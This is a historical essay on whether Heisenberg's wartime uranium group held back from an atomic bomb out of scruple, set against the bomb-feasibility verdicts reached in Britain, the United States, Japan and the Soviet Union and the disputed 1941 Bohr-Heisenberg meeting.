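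Heisenberg's answer was less clear. He said they had not been "100% anxious to do it", but that even if they had been, the state trusted them so little that they would have struggled to get approval. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that by 1942 the state trusted him enough to let him travel to occupied countries and to Switzerland. Diebner blamed officials who wanted immediate results. Weizsäcker then said they had all been convinced the bomb could not be finished during the war. Heisenberg corrected him, saying he had been certain they could make a reactor but had never thought they would make a bomb, and that "at the bottom of my heart I was really glad". Soon afterwards Weizsäcker urged the others to stop making excuses and admit they had not wanted to succeed.

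Weizsäcker's two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the physicists were all sure that a bomb was out of reach, they had little to refuse. Later that night, alone with Hahn, Heisenberg moved closer to Weizsäcker's position. According to the British officer's summary, he said that the physicists might have succeeded if they had cared only about a German victory, but that they did not want Hitler to win. Bagge disagreed. He told Diebner that it was "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted success, and added, "That may be so in his case, but not for all of us."

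The conversation is better evidence than the men's later statements because they were probably unaware of the microphones and were talking within hours of the news, before they had agreed on a common account. But they had also just learned that the Americans had beaten them in their own field, and it was more comforting to think they had chosen not to compete. By the next morning, Weizsäcker was already predicting that history would record that the Germans had developed a peaceful reactor under Hitler while the Americans and British built "this ghastly weapon of war".

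Foreign colleagues would respect the physicists for having refused Hitler a bomb, but Gerlach, the project's last administrator, warned that Germans would regard them as saboteurs and that they would not stay alive for long. Popp and de Klerk suggest that this is why the scientists did not speak about refusing after the war. That may be true, but it means that claiming scruples and keeping quiet about them could both have been self-serving.

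Laue, who had less to defend than the others, left two accounts. On 7 August 1945 he wrote to his son in the United States that nobody had believed there would be a bomb in the near future, and that "basically none of us" had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. In his 1959 letter he recalled that during those same days he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view, and that Heisenberg had mostly been silent. The later letter may be more independent, because in 1945 Laue may have been repeating what he had just heard the others say, but it relies on his memory of events fourteen years earlier.

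In his original diary, Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists had not "lift[ed] a finger" to help separate uranium-235. When he and Diebner published an essay on the project in the 1950s, they included a doctored version of the diary that left out this complaint and gave the impression that the Germans had never thought seriously about a bomb. The original entry suggests that at least one member of the group wanted faster progress and thought his seniors were not helping.

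### What Heisenberg said in 1967

Heisenberg gave a fuller account of his motives in his interview with Ermenc, an American professor, on 29 August 1967. He said the physicists had been careful not to ask for too much money at the June 1942 meeting with Speer, because they feared being ordered to build bomb factories, "the last thing we wanted". They asked for just enough to continue with the reactor. Ermenc mentioned a report that the officials had found the sum ridiculously low and concluded that the work could not be important. Heisenberg confirmed this and called it "a very clear intention of ours".

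He then qualified the story. "I wouldn't like to idealize this", he said, because they had also acted for their personal safety. If thousands of people had worked on a bomb and produced nothing, the consequences for the physicists could have been "extremely disagreeable". Popp and de Klerk cite a similar warning from Abraham Esau, who ran the project for the Research Council in 1943. Esau told scientists not to talk too much about a bomb unless they wanted to spend two years behind barbed wire, and said they would be lost if there was still no bomb after that.

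Heisenberg gave this interview 25 years after the meeting, when his reputation abroad was at stake and a new book by David Irving had described a German race for the bomb, a picture he wanted to correct. But he also volunteered unflattering motives, such as fear and the wish to use the war to pay for interesting physics, which makes them easier to believe. His memory for detail was unreliable. In the Der Spiegel interview eight weeks earlier, he said the physicists had told Milch that an American bomb was unlikely before the end of 1944, but he told Ermenc that the date they gave was the summer of that year.

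The text of his June 1942 talk, which historians did not have in 1967, supports him only in part. He was cautious about explosives and emphasised how much work remained. But he also told Speer and the generals that Germany could hardly risk dropping the subject while the Americans were pursuing it. If the war with America lasted several more years, he said, nuclear energy might suddenly play a decisive part in it. He would hardly have said that if his only aim had been to keep officials uninterested. He seems to have wanted them interested enough to keep funding the work, but not enough to give him orders.

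The small request may also have had a more ordinary reason. Heisenberg told the same audience that the pace of the work depended largely on obtaining materials. A physicist waiting for deliveries might not have known how to spend much more money on his next experiment.

Heisenberg described the situation to Der Spiegel as a stroke of luck. He said the physicists had realised in about autumn 1941 that a bomb was possible but would take an effort that was, "thank God", beyond Germany's means. It had been "convenient for us" that they could honestly say so. He also denied that the Germans had been morally superior to the Americans and said that any rational person in their position would have acted as they did, which is close to saying that scruples had not been necessary.

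### Why their inaction cannot show whether they had scruples

According to Noll, Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor who knew many of the physicists, heard a group of them express relief in 1942 that there would be no German bomb in time for the war. Rosbaud reportedly called this nonsense and said that if they knew how to build one, they would present it to their Führer "on a silver platter".

We can put his objection more formally. Suppose a physicist values a working bomb at *V*, values what he would give up to attempt it at *C*, and thinks the attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding in time. Without scruples, he tries if *pV* is greater than *C*. If his scruples count against the attempt by a further amount *M*, he tries only if *pV* is greater than *C* + *M*. When *p* is close enough to zero, *pV* is less than *C*, so he will not try whether or not he has scruples.

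If a physicist thinks a bomb is hopeless, we can learn little about his scruples from seeing him hold back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he is equally likely to have scruples or not, and that he would hold back 99% of the time with them and 95% of the time without. Seeing him hold back then raises the probability that he has scruples from 50% to only 51%. If he instead thinks a bomb is within reach, and would hold back 70% of the time with scruples and 10% of the time without, seeing him hold back raises the probability from 50% to about 88%.

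The German physicists mostly thought a bomb was out of reach, so their inaction cannot show restraint. Some of them might well have refused to build a bomb they thought feasible, but they never faced that choice, unless there was a time when the verdict was still open.

The German physicists may have faced this choice between the summer of 1940 and the autumn of 1941. Heisenberg later recalled, in a passage Noll quotes, that from September 1941 they saw "an open road ahead of us" to the bomb. Weizsäcker told the American broadcaster WGBH that they had thought they would probably be unable to make bombs, but that it was "not quite impossible". Their actions in these months are mixed evidence of scruples. Weizsäcker had volunteered his idea for a new explosive to the army in 1940, which counts against early scruples. Wirtz's later patent application, however, did not mention explosives. Heisenberg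 and Weizsäcker then visited Bohr. They later said they had gone to seek his help in preventing all nuclear weapons, but Bohr remembered nothing about preventing a German one.

Another test is to compare members of the group who had different politics. Diebner and Bagge had joined the Nazi party, while Heisenberg and Hahn had not. If scruples were the reason nobody worked on bomb physics, the party members should have been more likely to do it. Diebner may have been keener, since he probably helped write the army report that asked for an industrial effort. But Popp and de Klerk find no bomb physics from anyone in the project. This suggests that something other than scruples was enough to prevent it, such as the tasks the army had assigned or the habit of leaving theory to Heisenberg. The test is weak, because joining the party does not prove that someone was willing to build a bomb, and Diebner's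 colleagues thought him a mediocre scientist.

Relief is slightly better evidence of an objection to the bomb than inaction, because a physicist who would gladly have built it should have been disappointed by the army's decision. Gottstein, in *Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in 1941 and the Bohr letters*, asks how Heisenberg and Weizsäcker could have avoided building a bomb that was within reach without dying as saboteurs. If that was their worry, they had some objection to building it. But Heisenberg also feared punishment for failure and the loss of control over his own project, and either fear could have made him glad of the decision even if he had no moral objection to the bomb.

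Popp and de Klerk doubt that the verdict spared anyone the choice. They argue that Hitler's decisions were rarely rational, and that he could have ordered a bomb whatever the experts thought of its chances. The physicists also had opportunities to win favour by promising one, as scientists in other fields did with projects that violated ordinary ethical standards. This is a fair objection to Gottstein. A pessimistic estimate made the choice much easier to avoid, but the physicists could still have exaggerated the chances of success, and they did not promise a bomb.

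### Could reluctance have produced the verdict?

Physicists who did not want a bomb might have avoided the calculations that could have shown it to be feasible, and then sincerely reported that it was not. Their reluctance would then have led to the verdict, whereas so far we have assumed that the verdict led them to do nothing. Popp and de Klerk adopt this idea from Michael Frayn, who wrote the play *Copenhagen* (1998). Frayn wrote that if Heisenberg withheld the fatal knowledge, he withheld it from himself.

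This would explain why Heisenberg never worked out the critical mass, why he turned down the cyclotrons, and why nobody pursued plutonium. Physicists are usually curious about such problems. Heisenberg told Der Spiegel that every physicist feels the temptation of an elegant technical problem, and that the question is what the rest of his conscience contributes.

But Heisenberg was also careless about the reactor, which he did want. Popp and de Klerk note that he was wrong about reactors regulating themselves, that this mistake could have killed the experimenters if they had succeeded, and that he left it uncorrected throughout the war. Meanwhile he was publishing on elementary particles and cosmic rays. Walker thinks he lost interest in the theoretical problem after finishing his report in early 1940. If he could neglect the theory of a reactor he was trying to build, we do not need a hidden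 moral motive to explain why he neglected the theory of a bomb nobody had asked him for.

If reluctance did shape the verdict, Heisenberg did not show restraint as defined here, because he avoided concluding that he could succeed. His scruples would still have made a difference, but they would have given weak protection, since another physicist could have done the calculation. Fritz Houtermans, who worked outside the Uranium Club, outlined a reactor for producing plutonium in August 1941.

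### Was the reactor work relaxation?

Heisenberg kept working on the reactor until 1945, knowing that it would produce plutonium. He told Ermenc that the Germans had decided bombs could not be developed during the war and that "we would leave it for a later time". He seems to have relaxed because he thought the danger was years away.

Heisenberg might have answered that he did take a precaution. He, Weizsäcker and Wirtz had agreed that "these things must remain in our hands", so that they could always control what happened. But he conceded that they could keep control only by not making bombs, because a large project would have been taken away from them. Their control therefore depended on officials still believing that a bomb was too far off. They could not have relied on that if the reactor had worked, because officials had already heard about plutonium and Diebner was running his own reactor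 experiments for the army. Heisenberg replied that even with a reactor in early 1944, Germany would have needed at least two or three more years to make enough plutonium, and nobody would have started such a project so late. That may be right, but he was again relying on an estimate of time instead of a safeguard.

The physicists also neglected ordinary laboratory safety. According to Popp and de Klerk, their reactor experiments had no control rods to stop a chain reaction and no protection against radiation. Popp and de Klerk infer that the physicists never meant to reach a self-sustaining reaction. Heisenberg's belief that a reactor would regulate itself explains the missing precautions at least as well, and the last experiment, in 1945, came close to a self-sustaining reaction. Here he was relaxed because he had overlooked the danger, not because it seemed distant.

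### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The table lists the kind of evidence that would favour each explanation, and the nearest thing that historians have.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral refusal (Jungk, Powers) | A private wartime statement by a physicist that he was holding back a bomb he thought feasible | Ladenburg's third-hand message; Rosbaud's claim in 1945 that Heisenberg's circle had written to colleagues abroad promising to stick to basic research. Popp and de Klerk looked for one such letter in a Dutch recipient's papers and did not find it |
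| Scientific failure (Goudsmit, Rose) | A wartime calculation of a critical mass in tons, and an official who relied on it | Heisenberg's confusion in August 1945 |
| Official decision, willing scientists (Walker) | Proposals for work on a bomb that officials rejected | The army report's request for an industrial effort |
| Shying away (Popp and de Klerk) | Army papers about avoiding a bomb programme, or results that scientists suppressed | Heisenberg's later admission that he opposed Harteck's experiment |
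| Relief (Gottstein) | A letter or diary from 1941 or 1942 that welcomes the verdict | Heisenberg's reported remark to his wife |

The best evidence of restraint would be a pair of estimates from about the same time, with Heisenberg telling the army that a bomb would take, say, five years while privately expecting it to take two. The closest pair we have, his private letter of October 1941 and his lecture to officials the following February, suggests that he was not holding back. Even allowing for secrecy in the letter, there is no sign that he was privately more hopeful about a bomb than he let the government believe.

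## What did scientists in other countries do with their own estimates?

In the autumn of 1939 James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, thought an atomic bomb was out of reach. In a 1969 interview, the American Institute of Physics' *James Chadwick*, he recalled that a senior official in the government's science department had asked him whether fission had any military use. Chadwick used a published American measurement of how readily uranium fissions to calculate that a bomb would need close to a ton of uranium-235, much the same figure that Heisenberg improvised on the night of the Hiroshima bombing. Nobody could separate that much, so Chadwick replied that he saw little in the idea.

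Chadwick then checked his answer, which Heisenberg never did during the war. Over Christmas he decided that the American figure looked too low, and that the matter was too important to rely on someone else's measurement. About half his staff had left to work on radar, and he had to pay for the experiments mostly from existing grants. He eventually found a value three or four times as high, which meant the critical mass had to be much smaller than he had thought. His letters to the official are probably lost, and we have only his memory of these events, but he had no obvious reason to invent a mistaken first verdict.

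### How the British came to expect a bomb

While Chadwick was still measuring, Frisch and Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, guessed the missing number and got a far more hopeful result. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* put the critical mass at about a pound. They said they could not estimate the cost reliably but thought it "certainly not prohibitive". Their figure for the critical mass was much too low, which made a bomb look easier to build than it was.

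They then considered Germany. All the relevant data had appeared in print, so German scientists might already be building the weapon, though quite possibly none of them had thought of it. No shelter would protect people against it, and the only effective reply was the threat of a similar bomb. They warned that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They still concluded that Britain should start building one at once, even if it never meant to attack with it, because they feared that someone else would have it first.

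The government set up a group of scientists, later code-named the MAUD Committee, to look into the idea. The committee's chairman approved its report in July 1941 (Nuclear Museum, *MAUD Committee Report*, 1941). The members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They asked for the highest priority for the work.

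The committee also wrote that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon. An estimate that the bomb would come too late for the war would therefore not have ended the discussion in London, as it did in Berlin.

Chadwick, who wrote much of the report, had realised that spring that a bomb was inevitable, because other countries would have the same ideas and one of them would act on them. He could talk to hardly anyone about it, and he began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking every night in 1969. Despite his dread, he continued the work. A physicist who believes that somebody will build the bomb whatever he does can refuse to take part, but he can't expect his refusal to prevent it.

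### Two meanings of "conservative"

Scientists in the United States had argued about the same problem in early 1939, before anyone had shown that a chain reaction was possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, described the argument in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. He had asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to warn Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, that fission might lead to bombs and that they should keep quiet about it. Fermi's response was "Nuts!"

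Rabi and Szilard asked Fermi what he meant. He said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When they pressed him for a number, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about what being conservative required. Suppose a chain reaction is possible with probability *p*, a German lead would do harm *L*, secrecy has a chance *q* of preventing that harm, and secrecy itself does harm *c*. Secrecy is worthwhile if *pqL* is greater than *c*. With *p* at ten per cent and *q* at one half, *L* need only be more than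 twenty times *c*, so Fermi could accept Szilard's precaution without raising his estimate.

They soon had evidence about *p*. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group found them too. Both groups submitted papers but asked the journal to hold them back. Fermi wanted to publish but went along with the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same discovery. Fermi now thought secrecy was pointless, in effect putting *q* near zero. Szilard thought Joliot would agree to secrecy if the Americans stayed silent, since he would be giving away his results and getting none in return. The head of the department decided to publish.

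Szilard was telling a story in which he had been right, and people who warn about AI still tell it. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which accompanies a book on the subject, is one example. We should be a little careful with the story, because people rarely retell conversations about a ten per cent danger that never materialised.

Over the next two years the American government stayed closer to Fermi's idea of caution. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) traces the funding. The navy gave $1,500 after Fermi spoke to its officers in March 1939. Szilard then drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and an adviser delivered it in October. Roosevelt supposedly remarked that the point was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". He had a committee set up under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, and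 the army and navy provided $6,000 for it.

In May 1941 a group from the National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the work. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* asked for a much stronger effort over the next six months, though his group thought fission was unlikely to matter militarily within two years. Briggs then proposed spending $583,000. The government's research committee granted $241,000, although its head, the engineer Vannevar Bush, already knew that the British were becoming almost certain of a bomb.

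When the MAUD report reached Briggs, he filed it without showing it to his scientists. As Ord recounts, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence what the British had found. Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October and asked Compton for another report. Compton's committee was not allowed to see the MAUD report, so its calculations were a partial check on the British results. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) report, dated 6 November, warned that fission explosives might dominate warfare within a few years. According to Reed, it estimated that the work would take three to four years with every possible effort and cost $80 million to $130 million.

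Bush passed this to Roosevelt on 27 November, and the president approved all its recommendations. Eight days later, German Army Ordnance put its own question to its scientists, but it was willing to wait only about nine months. Roosevelt accepted a wait of three years or more, though his country was not yet in the war. Heisenberg remembered estimating five years for Germany, which is not enough longer than the American figure to explain why one government went ahead and the other gave up.

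### Japan and the Soviet Union

The Japanese verdict is the closest to Heisenberg's. A navy committee met between July 1942 and March 1943 to decide whether a bomb was feasible. Yoshio Nishina, Japan's leading nuclear physicist and a former student of Bohr's, took part, and Yamazaki, Kaji and Ichikawa's *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia* describes him as its chairman. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), the committee thought that Japan would need ten years to build a bomb, and that the Americans were probably working on one but neither they nor the Germans could finish one during the war.

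The calculation may not have been the only reason for this conclusion. Yamazaki and colleagues found minutes of another navy council which suggest that the committee was influenced by a strong objection from Hantaro Nagaoka, an older physicist. A junior member who thought the job would take five years might have hesitated to say so.

After the committee disbanded, Nishina kept working for the army, which had authorised his laboratory to study a bomb in April 1941. Another branch of the navy started a project in Kyoto with less than $80,000. Some historians think Nishina used the army's interest to pay for his cyclotrons, and the project also kept his young researchers out of the armed forces. The general who served as his military liaison put little pressure on him. When told that a bomb would take 10 kilograms of uranium, the general asked why they could not use 10 kilograms of ordinary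 explosive. Nishina seems to have had no qualms about using the project this way because he saw no chance of a bomb before the war ended. That is relaxation, and it went further than Heisenberg's, since Nishina's project was officially meant to lead to a weapon.

When Nishina closed his project in June 1945, he may still have thought that not even the United States could build a bomb during the war. Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan* reports that the American weapons physicist Herbert York believed Nishina had said so at the time. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of Nishina, he saw a copy of the American announcement the day after Hiroshima was bombed, and he confirmed to his government that its claims were true.

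Three American physicists assumed that their Japanese colleagues had understood the principle all along. On 9 August they wrote to Ryokichi Sagane, who had worked with them in the United States and had advised the Japanese navy on fission. They reminded him that he had long known a country with enough resources could build a bomb, and urged him to convince his leaders that more bombs would follow. *The atomic bomb* (2026) reproduces the letter.

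Soviet scientists had an official fission programme from 1939, but several senior physicists expected practical uses to be many years away. The government gave the work much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941. In the spring of 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign of a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British work. The government restarted the programme later that year, though Ord counts only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff on it in 1943.

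The Japanese navy committee had noticed the same silence in the American journals and worried about it too, but still decided that the Americans could not finish a bomb in time. Szilard had wanted secrecy so that the Germans would not learn what was possible. By 1942, however, the missing papers were themselves a clue, and how readers interpreted them depended on how hard they already thought it was to build a bomb.

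Hiroshima removed that doubt for everyone by proving that a large industrial country could build a bomb within a few years of deciding to. Within two weeks Stalin had put the Soviet project under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and given it priority for the country's resources. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. Spying and captured German uranium also saved them time, so the effect of the proof is easier to see in Heisenberg's lecture at Farm Hall, which he prepared with no laboratory and no new data beyond the news reports.

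| Country | Date | Verdict | Belief about rivals | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | July 1941 | Practicable; first material by end of 1943 | Germany may be on the same track | Committee asks for highest priority; scientists join the American project in 1943 |
| United States | November 1941 | Three to four years; $80–130 million | Germany may get there first | Roosevelt approves a full programme |
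| Germany | Winter 1941–42 | Possible, but not soon | Americans also years away, by later accounts | Army gives up the project; reactor research continues |
| Japan (navy) | March 1943 | Ten years | Neither Germany nor America can finish in wartime | Committee disbands; two small projects carry on |
| Soviet Union | 1941 | Possible, but distant | Little information | Low priority after the German invasion |
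| Soviet Union | 1942–43 | Worth investigating | Britain and America are at work | Small programme restarts |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | Proven | America has the bomb | Crash programme |

### What the Allies believed about the German project

In Britain, Peierls and his assistant Klaus Fuchs, who was also spying for the Soviet Union, went through German physics journals and lists of university lectures. They found that most of the physicists they would have expected on a bomb project were still in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. This was evidence against a crash programme, though a government that wanted to hide one could have kept printing the lists. The British also had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, the editor who doubted the German physicists' relief, and Heisenberg's movements were suspiciously easy to follow. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had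 concluded that the German project was making no real progress.

American officials were more worried. Arjun Makhijani quotes an August 1943 report by the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project, which suggested that if the war dragged on, Germany might have "a usable bomb" first and the United States might have to withstand the first attacks before it could retaliate. But the same officials had apparently already stopped thinking of Germany as the target. *Always the target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, cites a May 1943 meeting at which they discussed using the first bomb against Japanese forces. The evidence for their assumptions is fragmentary, as the article notes.

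The Allies' own estimates also affected how they read intelligence about Germany. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls thought a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention, so they could infer nothing from the absence of a visible plant in Germany. Once the Americans had built Oak Ridge, they knew how big a plant had to be. Chadwick recalled being quite sure that the Germans had nothing on a large scale, because reconnaissance aircraft would have seen it. As building a bomb turned out to be harder than the British had thought, the Allies had less reason to fear that Germany was secretly building one.

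In late 1944 the American mission that followed the advancing armies captured Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. It later collected about 400 secret German reports and, as Popp and colleagues note, found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb.

### Who stopped when the threat had gone?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist from Chadwick's laboratory, went to Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. He later said that he and his colleagues had always worried about what Heisenberg was doing and never about the Japanese. He left when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

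Rotblat meets the test for restraint better than any of the Germans. He thought the bomb would work and was in a position to help build it, but he stopped when the reason he had given himself no longer held. His departure did not delay the bomb, since thousands of others kept working on it.

Chadwick, who had been surer than most that Germany had nothing, was among the scientists who stayed. He told his interviewer that he wanted to finish the bomb before the war ended, because otherwise nobody would know what it could do, and because other countries would take up the idea. He thought Russian physicists were bound to reach the same conclusions. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was simple scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. An official U.S. Army history quotes a scientist who recalled that in the early days, when they believed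 they were neck and neck with the Germans, "we spent little time thinking about the possible effects".

Szilard stayed in the project too, but after Germany's surrender he tried to limit the bomb's use. In June 1945 a group of Chicago physicists led by James Franck urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning. Chadwick thought a demonstration would waste scarce material. Einstein, who never worked on the bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. The government did little for two years after his letter, so he may have been too hard on himself.

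A few physicists refused to work on a bomb from the start. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, turned down an invitation in 1943 to join the British team going to Los Alamos, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, an old collaborator of Fermi's, declined to join the Allied work in Canada. Neither could have been sure a bomb would succeed, but the colleagues they refused thought it would, and the fear of Germany was still strong. Unlike Heisenberg, they could also refuse safely. Meitner was in neutral Sweden, and nobody would have treated her as a saboteur.

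### Verdict, fear or momentum?

Fear of Germany alone cannot explain why the Americans committed themselves. Roosevelt had heard the warning in October 1939, yet in June 1941 his officials were still giving the scientists less than half of what they asked for. The British verdict that a bomb was practicable arrived that summer, and by the end of November Roosevelt had approved a programme costing hundreds of times as much. The United States was also closer to war by then, and Oliphant and Lawrence were lobbying hard. But the order of events suggests that officials would not act on their fear until somebody told them a bomb was practicable.

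A favourable estimate was not enough either, because a government also had to be willing to wait and able to pay. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study in the US Defense Department's files, puts more weight on central direction and on the freedom to spend in wartime. The Japanese army and navy ran separate projects, while the Americans eventually put theirs under one general, Leslie Groves. Central direction helps explain why the American programme succeeded once it had started, but it is less useful for explaining the decision to start, because Roosevelt approved the programme ten months before Groves took charge.

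Momentum best explains why the Manhattan Project continued after 1944. By then it had employed well over a hundred thousand people and was close to producing a result. Smaller projects, such as Nishina's in Tokyo and Heisenberg's in Germany, also continued after discouraging assessments, but momentum cannot explain why any of these projects began.

It is hard to separate the effect of a country's own estimate from the effect of its fear of an enemy bomb, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A physicist who finds that his own side could build a bomb in three years will suspect that the enemy can too. The MAUD Committee reasoned this way when it wrote that its line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". A physicist who finds that his side would need ten years will worry less about the enemy, as the Japanese committee did. So a government's two reasons to hurry, that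 it could build a bomb and that the enemy might build one first, both depended on the same estimate. The Soviet case does not help separate the two, since Stalin learned from spies and then from Hiroshima both that a bomb was feasible and that another country was ahead.

Perhaps only three of the judgements in the table were also independent: the British, the German and the Japanese. The American decision followed from the British verdict, and the Soviet decision drew on both. Only the British judgement was favourable, and for a while it might easily have been unfavourable too. Chadwick had already told his government that the idea had little promise, and Frisch and Peierls reached their encouraging answer partly by guessing a number that was too high.

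## Does "possible but very hard" make it easier to refrain together?

Heisenberg came to believe that the difficulty of building an atomic bomb had briefly given physicists the power to prevent it. He argued this in a letter of 18 January 1957 to Jungk, who had asked about his wartime talk with Bohr (*Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*). If a bomb had been impossible, he wrote, there would have been no problem, and if it had been easy, physicists could not have stopped anyone from building it. Because a bomb was possible but would take an enormous effort, he thought physicists had "a decisive amount of influence over the subsequent events".

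Heisenberg was thinking first of physicists' influence over their own governments. Physicists could truthfully say that atomic bombs would probably play no part in the war, or that with every conceivable effort they just might, so an honest adviser could choose which to stress. Heisenberg thought events had borne out both statements, since the Americans did build a bomb but could not use it against Germany.

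An agreement among physicists in all the warring countries would have gone further than discouraging advice to each government. Heisenberg recalled asking Bohr whether everyone might agree not to attempt atomic bombs, "since they could only be produced with a huge technical effort anyhow". By his account, Bohr answered that it was hopeless to try to influence what individual countries did, and that physicists naturally worked on weapons for their own side in a war. A physicist can play down a bomb to his own government without anyone's help, but before he joins an agreement he has to believe that physicists on the other side will keep it and that their government cannot replace them.

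Heisenberg also admitted that in 1941 the prospects of a bomb were "immeasurably greater" in America than in Germany, which had driven out many of its best physicists and neglected its laboratories. So if both sides had abstained, Germany would have given up little and escaped a great danger. He conceded that his idea was indirectly, "if one wants to exaggerate the point, a proposition in favor of Hitler". He recalled being aware of this during the talk and suspected that Bohr might have been too.

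### Two memories of one conversation

Heisenberg arrived in Copenhagen on Monday 15 September 1941 and left the following Sunday, though he later told Jungk that he had visited around the end of October. The New York Review of Books gives the September dates in its introduction to a letter he wrote to his wife during the visit, which it published in 2003. He spent at least three evenings with Bohr that week. On the last, Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart sonata, so they were still on speaking terms even if they had already quarrelled. Heisenberg also wrote that in political conversations it had fallen to him "to defend our system". He did not mention uranium in the letter, and promised to tell his wife everything when he got home.

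Bohr read part of the letter to Jungk in the Danish edition of Jungk's book and drafted a reply, which he never sent. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* dates the draft to late 1957 or early 1958. Bohr wrote more notes and drafts on the subject in the last two years of his life, and his family released all of these documents in 2002.

The first draft, which Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* reproduces in English, is friendly in tone but contradicts Heisenberg almost throughout. Bohr wrote that he remembered every word, that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had been sure Germany would win, and that they had thought it foolish of the Danes to refuse German offers of cooperation. He said Heisenberg had spoken vaguely but had given him the firm impression that, under Heisenberg's leadership, "everything was being done in Germany to develop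 atomic weapons". Heisenberg had described Bohr as shocked to hear that a bomb was possible. Bohr replied that he had known this for years and had instead been alarmed to hear that Germany was in a race to have one first.

Bohr did not remember any proposal to abstain. In the later drafts, quoted by the physicist and historian Gerald Holton, he found it "incomprehensible" that Heisenberg claimed to have hinted that German scientists would do all they could to prevent a bomb. His son Aage Bohr wrote in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that nobody mentioned a plan for mutual abstention, either during this visit or when the German physicist Hans Jensen came later. Holton concludes that Bohr disputes every major point of Heisenberg's account.

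Gottstein believes that Heisenberg and Bohr talked past each other. In 1969 he asked Heisenberg about the visit and dictated the answer into a recorder straight afterwards. According to Gottstein's *New insights?* (2002), Heisenberg had meant to ask about an agreement, but Bohr broke off the conversation as soon as he heard that a bomb was possible in principle, before Heisenberg could say how difficult it would be. This contradicts the 1957 letter, in which Heisenberg wrote that he had told Bohr about the huge effort required, asked about an agreement and received an answer. If Gottstein is right, Heisenberg remembered an exchange that he had only intended to have, and Bohr was right that nobody proposed anything.

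Heisenberg's wife gave a third motive in her memoir, which The New York Review of Books quotes. She wrote that he wanted to signal that Germany neither would nor could build a bomb, hoping the Americans would then give up their own project. If so, he was asking only the Americans to stop, since Germany had nothing to give up.

Bohr and Heisenberg were both writing at least fifteen years after the visit, in response to a book that had made it famous. Bohr had discussed the conversation thoroughly with colleagues soon afterwards, which may have helped him remember it. Heisenberg warned Jungk that his wording could not be accurate, and said he had spoken in allusions because he feared being reported. Gottstein reports that Weizsäcker later thought Heisenberg should have told Bohr at once that the Germans were studying atomic weapons, and asked whether physicists everywhere could work in such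 a way that nobody produced a bomb. Heisenberg probably went to Copenhagen with a question like this in mind, but he is unlikely to have asked it clearly enough for Bohr to recognise it.

### Two similar verdicts and no agreement

Bohr also doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war. In June 1939 he told an audience in Birmingham that the technical preparations would be so large that nobody knew how soon they could be completed. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, writes that Bohr still held this view when Heisenberg came, and that he declined a secret British invitation in early 1943 for this reason. Aage Bohr says his father expressed scepticism to Heisenberg because of the technical difficulties.

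Heisenberg and Bohr both thought a bomb was possible but very hard, yet this did not bring them closer to an agreement, partly because of secrecy. Heisenberg could not propose that everyone give up work on a bomb without revealing that he knew a good deal about it. Bohr, whose country was under German occupation, concentrated on what Heisenberg had revealed. In his last drafts he was still asking who in the German government had authorised Heisenberg to raise such a dangerous subject.

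Bohr also could not speak for the Allies. He knew nothing of the British and American work, and two months earlier the MAUD Committee had told the British government that a bomb was practicable. Even if Bohr had passed on a clear proposal, it would have reached people who no longer shared his view that a bomb was impracticable and who feared that Germany was ahead.

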